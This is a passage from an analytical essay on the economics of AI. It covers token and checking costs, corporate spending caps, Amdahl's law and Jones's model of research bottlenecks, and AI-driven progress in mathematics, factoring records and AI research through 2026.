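(token cost + checking cost) ÷ chance of success < value of the result.

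The left side is the cost of a successful outcome, the measure that OpenAI's Friar proposed. The value of the result is at most what it would cost to get the same result another way, because nobody should pay more than that. If an employee could do the job for $200, AI has to cost less than $200.

Employees have little reason to follow this rule when their employer pays for the tokens. They gain from any use that helps them, even if it costs the company more than it is worth, and a leaderboard gives them a reason to continue after the use stops helping. A cap makes employees choose between uses again, although it does not distinguish valuable tasks from trivial ones.

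Whether the model or the checking costs more depends on whether an engineer or automatic tests check the work. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million for input it has recently read, and $40 per million output tokens (Willison). Suppose an agent reads four million tokens to fix a software fault, 90% of them at the lower rate, and writes 50,000. That attempt costs $6.64. An engineer on Uber's median pay costs about $165 an hour, so a 20-minute review costs $55. Automatic tests might cost ten cents. If 70% of attempts succeed, the costs compare as follows.

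| | Engineer checks | Automatic tests check |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | $6.64 | $6.64 |
| Checking per attempt | $55.00 | $0.10 |
| Cost per successful fix | $88 | $9.63 |
| Cost per successful fix if tokens were free | $79 | $0.14 |

When an engineer checks an AI's fix, free tokens would cut the total cost by only 11%. A fix worth $50 would not justify the engineer's time even if the tokens cost nothing. If automatic tests do the checking instead, the same fix costs far less than it is worth, and almost any fall in the token price directly lowers the buyer's cost. Cheaper tokens therefore expand the use of AI most where a computer can check the work.

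Some mistakes get past any check, and their expected cost belongs on the left side of the rule. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that for actions such as signing a contract or settling a payment, this cost is orders of magnitude larger than the cost of computing and grows with the size of the transaction. The argument is sound for these actions, where one error can cost more than years of tokens, but undetected mistakes matter much less in a draft that someone will rewrite anyway.

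Checking costs can also fall. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike (2026) described how he and his co-founder automated their software work one bottleneck at a time. When code piled up awaiting review, they automated the mechanical part of reviewing, and when checking the user interface became the slow step, they had agents attach demonstration videos. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) hypothesises that machine checking could have its own Jevons effect, with an organisation judging a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three because each judgement costs so little. The paper notes that this hypothesis would fail if people still had to review the machine's judgements at great expense.

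### Whether cost control slows the spread of AI

A company can cut its AI bill without using AI less by switching to a cheaper model or by routing, which means sending each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. The potential savings are large because prices vary widely. Demirer and colleagues found that the most expensive tenth of models cost 50 to 150 times as much as the cheapest tenth. If a company moved 80% of its tokens from an expensive model to one at a fiftieth of the price, its bill would fall by 78% with no fewer requests, provided the cheaper model did those jobs equally well.

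Many companies had not yet tried routing by mid-2025. In data from Microsoft's cloud service up to then, slightly more than half of firms used only one model, and most of the others did nearly all their work with one. Routing suits translation, where customers are content with cheap models, better than programming, where users move quickly to each new leading model. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of programming use in about nine weeks, but found no such decline in translation.

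A cap restricts use more directly, but a cap in dollars allows more use as prices fall. If the price of a given quality keeps falling 71% a year, $1,500 will buy more than three times as much of the same work a year from now. It will buy 13 times as much if prices fall 13-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the cheapest way to reach a given score. An employee who always switches to the newest and most expensive model will benefit less.

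Suppliers' revenue shows that such measures have not so far reduced total spending. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra, a research firm that drew on the company's filing for its stock market listing. Third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times that of a year earlier, and most of it came from charges for token use (MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026)). Revenue at OpenAI, its main rival, also grew, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, so Anthropic did not simply take business from OpenAI (The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*).

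Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, just after Uber's cap became public. Lower prices explain little of this. New model pricing and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), and without that reduction growth would have been about 52%. The rest may be partly due to customers' cost control, competition, a shortage of computing capacity, or the difficulty of repeating a quarter in which sales more than doubled, but revenue figures alone cannot separate these causes.

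Revenue can also be a misleading measure of demand, because some buyers pay less than the full cost of what they use. OpenAI's second-quarter operating loss was $12.3 billion, nearly twice its revenue, though that includes research and staff costs as well as the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss was only about 3% of revenue, so its customers are paying close to what the company spends, and they are still buying more.

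Spending is concentrated among buyers who seem unlikely to cut back. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, estimated that most revenue from metered access to models comes from the 10% of customers who spend the most, and that little of it was at risk for the rest of 2026. It also estimated that Meta spends roughly $50,000 a year per employee at list prices. Even so, it estimated that Meta accounts for only 3 to 5% of Anthropic's revenue, so the total would change little if one customer that large cut back.

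A cap like Uber's would not affect the typical company. Uber's limit for a single tool is about 130 times what the median company in Ramp's data spends per employee on all AI. In July, 44% of the businesses in that data paid for no AI tools. Some may see little use for AI, and others may not yet have reorganised their work around it. Cost control mainly affects how much the heaviest users use AI, and has little effect on how many companies adopt it.

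It is harder to say whether caps cut waste or useful work. There was certainly waste to cut, both in the trivial tasks reported at Amazon and in the costly, unproductive runs that Bai and colleagues measured, and a company could remove much of it without losing anything. But an engineer who reaches a cap near the end of the month may also abandon a valuable job. Caps affect heavy users most, and they are also the most likely to discover new uses for agents. Letting people exceed the cap helps only if managers can tell in advance which jobs will be valuable.

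No study has compared what teams produced before and after a spending cap. It is unclear how many Uber employees reach their cap, how often the company grants exceptions, and how much tokens beyond the cap would have been worth.

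## How much can cheap thinking speed up work that has other steps?

If AI made all the thinking in a project instant, the project would still take as long as its other steps. A team that spends half its time thinking and half running experiments could finish at most twice as fast. The limit on what the team gets for its money can be looser, because it can use the savings from cheaper thinking to run more experiments.

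### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. Suppose thinking takes up a share s of a project's time and becomes k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k).

The term 1 − s is the time the other steps need, and s/k is the remaining thinking time. As k grows, s/k approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − s).

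| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |

When thinking is 30% of the work, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole job nearly as much as unlimited intelligence could, but when it is 99%, most of the possible gain is still to come. Small errors in measuring the share matter most when the share is high, since the maximum speedup at 99% is ten times the maximum at 90%.

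Only thinking that holds up the rest of the project counts towards s. If a biologist analyses one batch of results while the next culture grows, doing the analysis instantly would not make the culture ready any sooner.

As thinking gets faster, the other steps take up a larger share of the total time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to fill more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, with computing capacity as another limit.

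### More copies and faster copies

Amdahl was concerned with the number of processors, and that version of his law matters for AI because customers can buy more copies of a model far more easily than a faster one. An OpenAI customer can pay extra to run Sol at most 2.5 times as fast, but can start a thousand ordinary copies at once.

A thousand copies of an AI model can read a thousand papers in the time one copy takes to read one. Extra copies help much less with serial work, where each step depends on the last, such as repairing a program that fails in a new place after each fix. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) treats such work as a hard limit on what parallel computing can gain. Its examples include simulating physical systems and making decisions in sequence.

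Copies of an AI also have to coordinate. In 1975 the software engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late project increases the communication it needs. Ten workers form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's and Brooks's arguments to AI agents, and assumes the serial part of the work is whatever is new enough to need human judgement. Its simulation results follow from that assumption, so they do not show how large the serial part is in real projects.

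The computer scientist John Gustafson gave the best-known reply to Amdahl in 1988. He argued that people who get more processors often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Similarly, a laboratory with a thousand agents might reanalyse every dataset it has collected while it waits for an experiment to finish. The experiment would take just as long, but the laboratory would learn more that year.

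### Jones's model of research

Amdahl's law describes one project with fixed steps. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin F. Jones asks the related question of how much faster a given research budget produces progress when AI improves. The answer depends on the share of research tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and how badly one weak task holds back the rest.

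Jones treats research as a large set of tasks that need one another, such as forming a hypothesis, preparing samples and analysing data. If r is the output of each task, then

progress is proportional to (average of r^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below zero.

This average gives extra weight to tasks that are going badly, and θ sets how much. At θ = 1 it would be the ordinary average, in which a good result on one task makes up for a poor one on another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is the average that applies to speeds over equal distances. A driver who covers half a route at 30 km/h and the other half instantly averages 60 km/h. As θ falls towards minus infinity, progress depends more and more on the worst task alone.

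Economists usually express the same property as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ). If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, buyers use σ% less of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 they can't substitute at all, as with left and right shoes. Harmonic averaging corresponds to σ = 0.5. When σ is below 1, a scarce input limits output no matter how plentiful the other becomes, but when σ is above 1, enough of one input can replace the other.

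In the model, people can do every task, and machines can do a share γ of them with average productivity M. "Machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible, and it uses a machine only where the machine produces at least as much per dollar as a person.

When machines become slightly more productive, progress speeds up in the short run by the percentage improvement multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. About two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries pays for labour, so Jones often used one third as the machines' share. Machines that were 10% better would then speed up progress by about 3%. The effect weakens as machines improve further, because a laboratory spends a smaller part of its budget on tasks that have become cheap.

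### The limit with infinitely good machines

To find the ceiling, let μ be the price of machine time, w the wage and H a person's productivity. One unit of work then costs μ/M from a machine and w/H from a person. When the laboratory divides its budget in the best way, the cost of a unit of progress in Jones's model is

[γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1), which equals 1 − σ.

When machines only just match people on cost and both unit costs are set to 1, the bracket adds up to 1. If machines become infinitely productive, μ/M falls to zero and the first term disappears, so a unit of progress costs (1 − γ)^(1/b). Progress per dollar therefore rises by a factor of (1 − γ)^(−1/b), or (1 − γ)^(−(θ − 1)/θ) in terms of θ.

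| Strength of bottlenecks | σ | Ceiling if machines do half the tasks | Ceiling if machines do 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest (θ → −∞) | 0 | 2× | 10× |
| θ = −1 | 0.5 | 4× | 100× |
| θ = −0.5 | 0.67 | 8× | 1,000× |

With the strictest bottlenecks and machines on half the tasks, the laboratory at first spends half its budget on machines. Once machine work is free, that money goes to the human tasks, so the laboratory gets twice as much human work done and progress doubles. This is Amdahl's law with shares of spending in place of shares of time. At θ = −1, the laboratory still doubles its human work, and the unlimited machine work also partly makes up for the human work that is still scarce. This second effect doubles progress again, which gives the ceiling of four.

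Jones used a lower figure, two, in a talk that appears in the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026). Two is the harmonic mean of one and infinity, and Jones said that "bottlenecks kill infinities". That limit is correct for a laboratory that keeps spending the same amount on human tasks. If the laboratory moves the money it saves on automated tasks to human tasks, the limit rises to four.

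Jones's calibrated examples assume that machines are already better value than people and account for a third of research spending, with bottlenecks set at θ = −1. If the machines became infinitely good at everything they now do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, and the rest still needed telescopes or particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

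Automating more tasks would speed up progress far more than making machines extremely good at a few. If infinitely good machines also took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, progress could be up to 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90%, up to 225 times. Jones also calculated what a tenfold acceleration would require, assuming that people now do half of all research tasks. AI would have to take over about half of people's tasks, however capable it was. If it took over 60%, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as now, and if it took over 80%, only about 10 times.

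All these figures describe the initial speedup. Some of it will fade if discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, as research on economic growth and computer chips suggests. Economists apply similar averaging to whole economies, where slow industries hold back overall growth.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

Jones based θ = −1 mainly on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it below zero in every one, with a median of about −1. That study measured how team members' abilities combine. Jones assumed that machines and people combine in the same way, which is plausible but untested.

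The history of research tools gives looser support. A computer takes about a minute to run a regression on a large dataset, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Jones sees no matching increase in how fast economists come to understand the economy, though he acknowledges that it is hard to know how to measure this.

AI companies offer a more direct test, because their research combines thinking with experiments that need scarce computing capacity. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its technical staff estimated they were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview as they would be without AI. The company estimated that its overall progress had sped up less than twofold, because researchers must still test promising ideas at scale. It thought that doubling the pace of overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold.

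Others think a much smaller gain would be enough. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a guess that research and development at Anthropic would reach double speed when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put it at about 5.3 times, using the formula

progress in AI methods = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45,

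and the assumption that better methods account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also considered exponents for staff between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible. With those values the requirement would range from about 4 to 21 times.

Some of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "productivity". Redwood Research meant staff doing everything faster, including meetings and thinking. It doubted that Anthropic's employees were anywhere near four times as fast in that sense, and its own rough guess was 1.55 times. It is a weaker claim that staff are four times faster at the tasks they now choose to do, since people do more of whatever AI makes easy. Making staff faster is also worth more than hiring extra staff of the same quality, for the same reason that a faster model is more useful than more copies.

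The formulas also differ on whether the speed of progress has a ceiling. Redwood Research's formula has σ = 1, so making staff faster would always speed up progress, though by smaller and smaller amounts. If σ is below 1, the speed of progress eventually levels off unless computing power also grows. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this limit among the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own improvement without more hardware.

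Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing looked like substitutes, with σ above 1, when they measured total research computing, but like complements, with computing as a bottleneck, when they accounted for the rising cost of experiments on models near the frontier. Four companies over ten years are too little data to choose between these results, so σ, the most important number in Jones's model, is uncertain even for a field whose companies closely track their own work.

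### Limits on money and limits on waiting

Jones's ceilings apply to progress per dollar. In the model, no task takes a minimum amount of time or has to come before another. Those assumptions suit a budget, because a laboratory can move money to whatever step is scarce, but it can't move time in the same way. A month saved on analysis does not shorten a month-long incubation.

Suppose a project needs a year of thinking and then a year-long experiment, and each costs $1 million. If thinking becomes free and instant, the same $2 million pays for two experiments. The team gets twice as many results, but the first still takes a year. If the experiments test separate ideas, they can run at the same time and both finish within that year, but if the design of the second depends on the outcome of the first, they take two years.

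The same reasoning applies to Jones's largest figure, a 225-fold speedup. In a field whose experiments last a year, progress that fast would have to come from running far more experiments at once, choosing better what to test, or finding methods that make the long experiment unnecessary, since each experiment could not be cut to a day and a half. For a foundation that funds hundreds of independent projects, many more results per dollar may be nearly as good as faster ones, but a patient who needs one particular treatment has to wait for its slowest sequence of steps.

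Some waits, such as a queue for a microscope, are budget limits because money can shorten them, but other waits can't be shortened that way. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark noted that more intelligence won't let people learn any sooner what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows it. Project schedules often record both kinds of delay as elapsed time, so the share of a project that AI cannot speed up may look larger than it is. Researchers have to measure how much of a laboratory's time is unavoidable waiting.

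### Changing the steps

The main objection to all these calculations is that they assume a fixed list of tasks. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between serial and parallel work among the law's assumptions, and finds that these assumptions no longer fit modern computers. They fit organisations even less well, because managers can drop a step, merge two or speed up one that used to be slow.

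The other steps may also get faster. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) models potential speed-ups of about 100 times for mainly cognitive research tasks and 25 times for mainly physical ones, with the help of robots and automated laboratories. These figures draw on striking individual successes, so they are better read as possibilities than as forecasts. At those rates, a project split evenly between the two kinds of task would go 40 times as fast. If the physical steps did not speed up, Amdahl's law would limit the project to going twice as fast. Even a small part that could not be sped up would undo much of the gain. If unavoidable waiting took up a tenth of the original time, and the rest were split evenly between thinking and physical work, the speed-up would fall from 40 times to about 8.

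Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as its engineers produced more code. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Claude now checks every proposed change before it joins the main code. This helps with the queue, but in a test on old changes, Claude would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Staff also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue, so choosing among them became harder.

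Redesign can also change which tasks are worth giving to AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, modelled production as a sequence of interdependent steps. They found that a firm may do best to give AI a step that people do better, if AI also does the steps on either side. If a person has to check the work each time it passes from AI back to people, three AI steps in a row need one check, while three separated by human steps need three. The researchers found the same pattern in existing automation, where AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. Counting the tasks that AI can do today may therefore understate the gains from rearranging the process.

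Cheap intelligence can also reduce some delays directly. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of software that searches health records for patients who qualify for a clinical trial. This would shorten recruitment, but not the time it takes to see whether the treatment works.

But a list of tasks can also grow because, as Jones noted, new research tools often create new work for people. The economist Bronwyn Hall, who commented on his paper, pointed to particle physics, where computers transformed some of the most important tasks, yet people still do a large share of the research. AI may likewise add tasks, such as checking its output, while taking over others. In September 2026, after a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate even AI research, though METR was uncertain about this.

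## Has AI moved faster in fields that need no laboratory?

If slow experiments hold AI back, fields without experiments should speed up first. Mathematics is close to a pure case, because a proof needs no samples, instruments or patients. AI research lies between mathematics and laboratory science. Its experiments run on chips, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to divide, but the experiments still take time and money. Comparing these fields with laboratory science gives a rough test of whether slow experiments limit AI. The test is rough because the fields also differ in other ways. For example, computers can check answers more easily in some fields than in others, and that might explain the same pattern.

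### Mathematics in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case, made up only 21% of the results.

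One result concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros still in question lie on one line, where their real part equals 1/2. Until October, mathematicians had excluded only a sliver of the strip around that line. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He guided the search and credited the model with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)).

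*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI models resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. The recent pace is at least about 70 times the earlier average, which was below one a year. An older estimate, from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, gives a similar baseline. It put the half-life of notable conjectures at about 100 years, which would mean resolving about one in 300 every six months, compared with about one in three in the six months to December 2026.

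A problem that is mentioned often is probably famous, but not necessarily difficult or useful to solve. AI companies also have good reason to aim their models at famous problems, so the rest of mathematics has probably sped up less. But the ranking does not depend on what a company chose to announce.

Most of these results were cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that they took an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000. Neither figure includes failed attempts. When OpenAI published ten earlier solutions in the summer, for less than $2,000 of tokens each, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. In October, OpenAI disclosed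 that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, still no more than a mathematician earns in a few months.

The hardest problems take more computing. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to get the zeta function result, and Leech and colleagues inferred that the result needed far more than three hours. For earlier work, the company had used swarms of 10,000 agents.

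### Factoring records

Breaking a code can take a great deal of computing as well as thought. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure because nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to split a large number into its prime factors. The public record for factoring such a number had stood at 829 bits since 2020, but it was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*. Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition reached 862 bits with its agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude.

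The agents contributed engineering work, adapting existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and making use of idle machines, but the chips still had to do the factoring. Weis concluded that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations that own a data centre's worth of these chips. AI removed much of the need for specialist programmers, and hardware now largely determines who can break such a key.

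### Checking the proofs

A mathematician may need months to check a long proof, so a sudden supply of proofs could have made checking the next bottleneck. Software has prevented this for part of the work. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, tests whether each step follows logically from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

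Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written by hand. No team of referees could have read it in a reasonable time. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it and announced the next day that every step was valid.

People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they care about, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement. This is easy for OpenAI's zeta function result, since the statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition from a shared library. It is harder for problems whose definitions nobody has yet written in Lean. The website Left to Solve, which invites people to point their AI agents at open problems and uses a proof checker to judge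 solutions, lists 57,410 problems. Only 1,939 of them, about 3%, have a statement in Lean.

Checks of the October release were much less complete. By October 10, 42% of the results had a full Lean proof, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts for errors within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level. These numbers are a poor guide to the true error rate, because experts could read only a small part of the release in four days.

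Errors matter more when new results build on one another. In the same release, OpenAI's model settled a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the release, so a serious mistake in either would invalidate the proof. When mathematicians take years to absorb a theorem, they usually find such mistakes before much depends on them, but a model that writes hundreds of papers at once can build on a theorem the same day.

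Most research papers have no equivalent of Lean. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (dshr, 2026) says AI has made papers and reviews so easy to write that submissions have multiplied and their quality has fallen, in a publishing system that was already overloaded. arXiv, the main website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. On October 1 it limited each person to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to post the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had put on the code-sharing site GitHub. Total submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

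### Understanding the results

A checked proof shows that a statement is true, but readers may still not know why. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but it ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

For practical purposes, the lack of understanding may matter more than the risk of error. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results (Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*). But he was sure that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372, they would use them to do new things, some of them practical. Someone has to read the papers first, and few people know any one of these subjects well enough to do that.

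Some of the papers are worth reading. Roman Sauer, who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems he thought could hardly be less related. An expert who finds a familiar idea in an unexpected place can immediately start using it elsewhere.

Long before AI, mathematics had more problems and papers than mathematicians could attend to. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks problems posed by the prolific twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved", but people had solved some of them years earlier without the site's users knowing (Quanta Magazine (2026)). AI can help find such overlooked solutions, because a model can search old papers far faster than a person can.

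Aaronson noted that people could also leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI, though he does not favour this. Human attention would then no longer limit applications, but people would understand less of the mathematics they rely on. Unlike the growth of a cell culture, the limit set by human attention has no natural minimum duration. It would end if people stopped wanting to understand results before using them, or if models got much better at explaining them.

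Good questions may run short too. Willison quoted a mathematician who compared the current use of fruitful open problems to mining a nonrenewable resource. New theorems usually raise new questions, but people may need time to work out which are worth asking.

### AI research and its need for computing

Researchers usually test an idea for training better models on small models first and then on larger ones, because some improvements disappear at scale. If AI produces many more ideas while the number of chips stays the same, researchers will have to wait for chips to test them. How much this slows progress depends on whether they can make up for the missing experiments by designing better ones or choosing more carefully which to run. If they can, σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, is above 1.

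Whitfill and Wu derived their two conflicting estimates of σ from the choices four AI companies made between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using a great deal more computing per researcher, then computing can stand in for labour. In their model,

ln(computing per researcher) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing) + a constant.

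Measured this way, σ was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the inputs cannot replace each other at all.

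The answers differ because the experiments grew. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and a company gives each researcher 25 times as much computing. Measured in raw computing, the company has responded strongly to the lower price, and σ is about 1.4. But if its largest model also takes 25 times as much computing to train, a full-size experiment costs two and a half times as much as before. The company still buys the same number of experiments per researcher, as if researchers' work could not replace any of them, so σ is zero when measured in full-size experiments.

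Both estimates are open to doubt. If raw computing were the right measure, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero, which counts against the optimistic estimate. That estimate also fell to 0.89 when the price of computing was calculated another way, slightly below the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

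The pessimistic version has weaker data behind it. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warned that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. Josh You of Epoch AI instead estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ unless the true ratio changed over time.

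Researchers may get around the limit by running smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Human researchers already make such predictions, which is part of why progress has been possible. If AI's skill at prediction stayed fixed, σ would not change, but AI that kept getting better at it would need less and less computing to test each idea.

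### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The computing limit matters most for the possibility that AI research could accelerate without more chips or people, because better AI would find better methods, which would produce still better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reduced this loop to a product of three numbers:

(how much research effort improves algorithms) × (how much AI capability adds to research effort) × (how much better algorithms raise capability) > 1.

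If the product of the three numbers is above 1, each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one and progress keeps accelerating. They set the first number at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort companies put into research have both roughly tripled each year. They took the third as 6.5, from studies of how capability rises with training. For the product to reach 1, the second number must be at least 0.15. This means one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimated from reported gains among AI engineers that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. At 9%, the product is about 0.6, so the loop strengthens progress but could not sustain an acceleration alone.

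This conclusion depends heavily on the first number. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the requirement from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the requirement. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of it is achieving less than the calculation assumes.

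A self-sustaining acceleration could also stop. Besides chips for experiments, Cunningham and colleagues list good training data, computing power to run the AI researchers, and the judgement of human researchers as possible bottlenecks. AI can at most double the speed of a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity. Progress may therefore come in spurts, with AI quickly improving the parts of model training it is good at, then stalling until the other parts improve.

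Measurements of how much AI helps researchers have risen but remain hard to interpret. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had sped up less than twofold. That estimate may be out of date, because it predates the models behind most of the results in mathematics, but it is far below the 70-fold increase in famous problems resolved. The two figures measure different things, but the larger gain is in mathematics, which does not have to wait for experiments, as we would expect if physical time limits progress.

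### Whether easy checking explains the pattern

AI may have moved first in mathematics because many answers there are easy to check, rather than because the field needs no laboratory. Developers improve models partly by letting them attempt a problem many times and reinforcing whatever led to a correct answer. This works best when a program can grade the attempts quickly and reliably, as it can with many mathematical answers and much computer code. If this explanation is right, AI should move quickly in any field where answers are easy to check.

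AI's slower progress in desk work than in mathematics suggests that physical time is not the only obstacle. Writing a report on a company's market or planning a research project needs no laboratory, yet all six models in Epoch AI's trial fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The difference also appears within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, where a program can score every attempt, but often fail at complex debugging. They expect AI to contribute more to making models run efficiently, which is cheap to test, than to designing new model architectures, which is expensive to test. Acceleration might therefore stay confined for some time to mathematics, coding and other work that is easy to check.

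The results in mathematics fit this explanation less neatly. Counterexamples are often the easiest results to check, because a computer can test them. Epoch AI built a set of open problems for which a program can check any proposed answer (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*). If models succeeded mainly where answers are easy to check, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of their results. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. More than half of OpenAI's October results also came without a complete machine-checked proof. Easy checking may have been essential for training these models, but they can evidently apply what they learned to problems whose answers are not easy to check.

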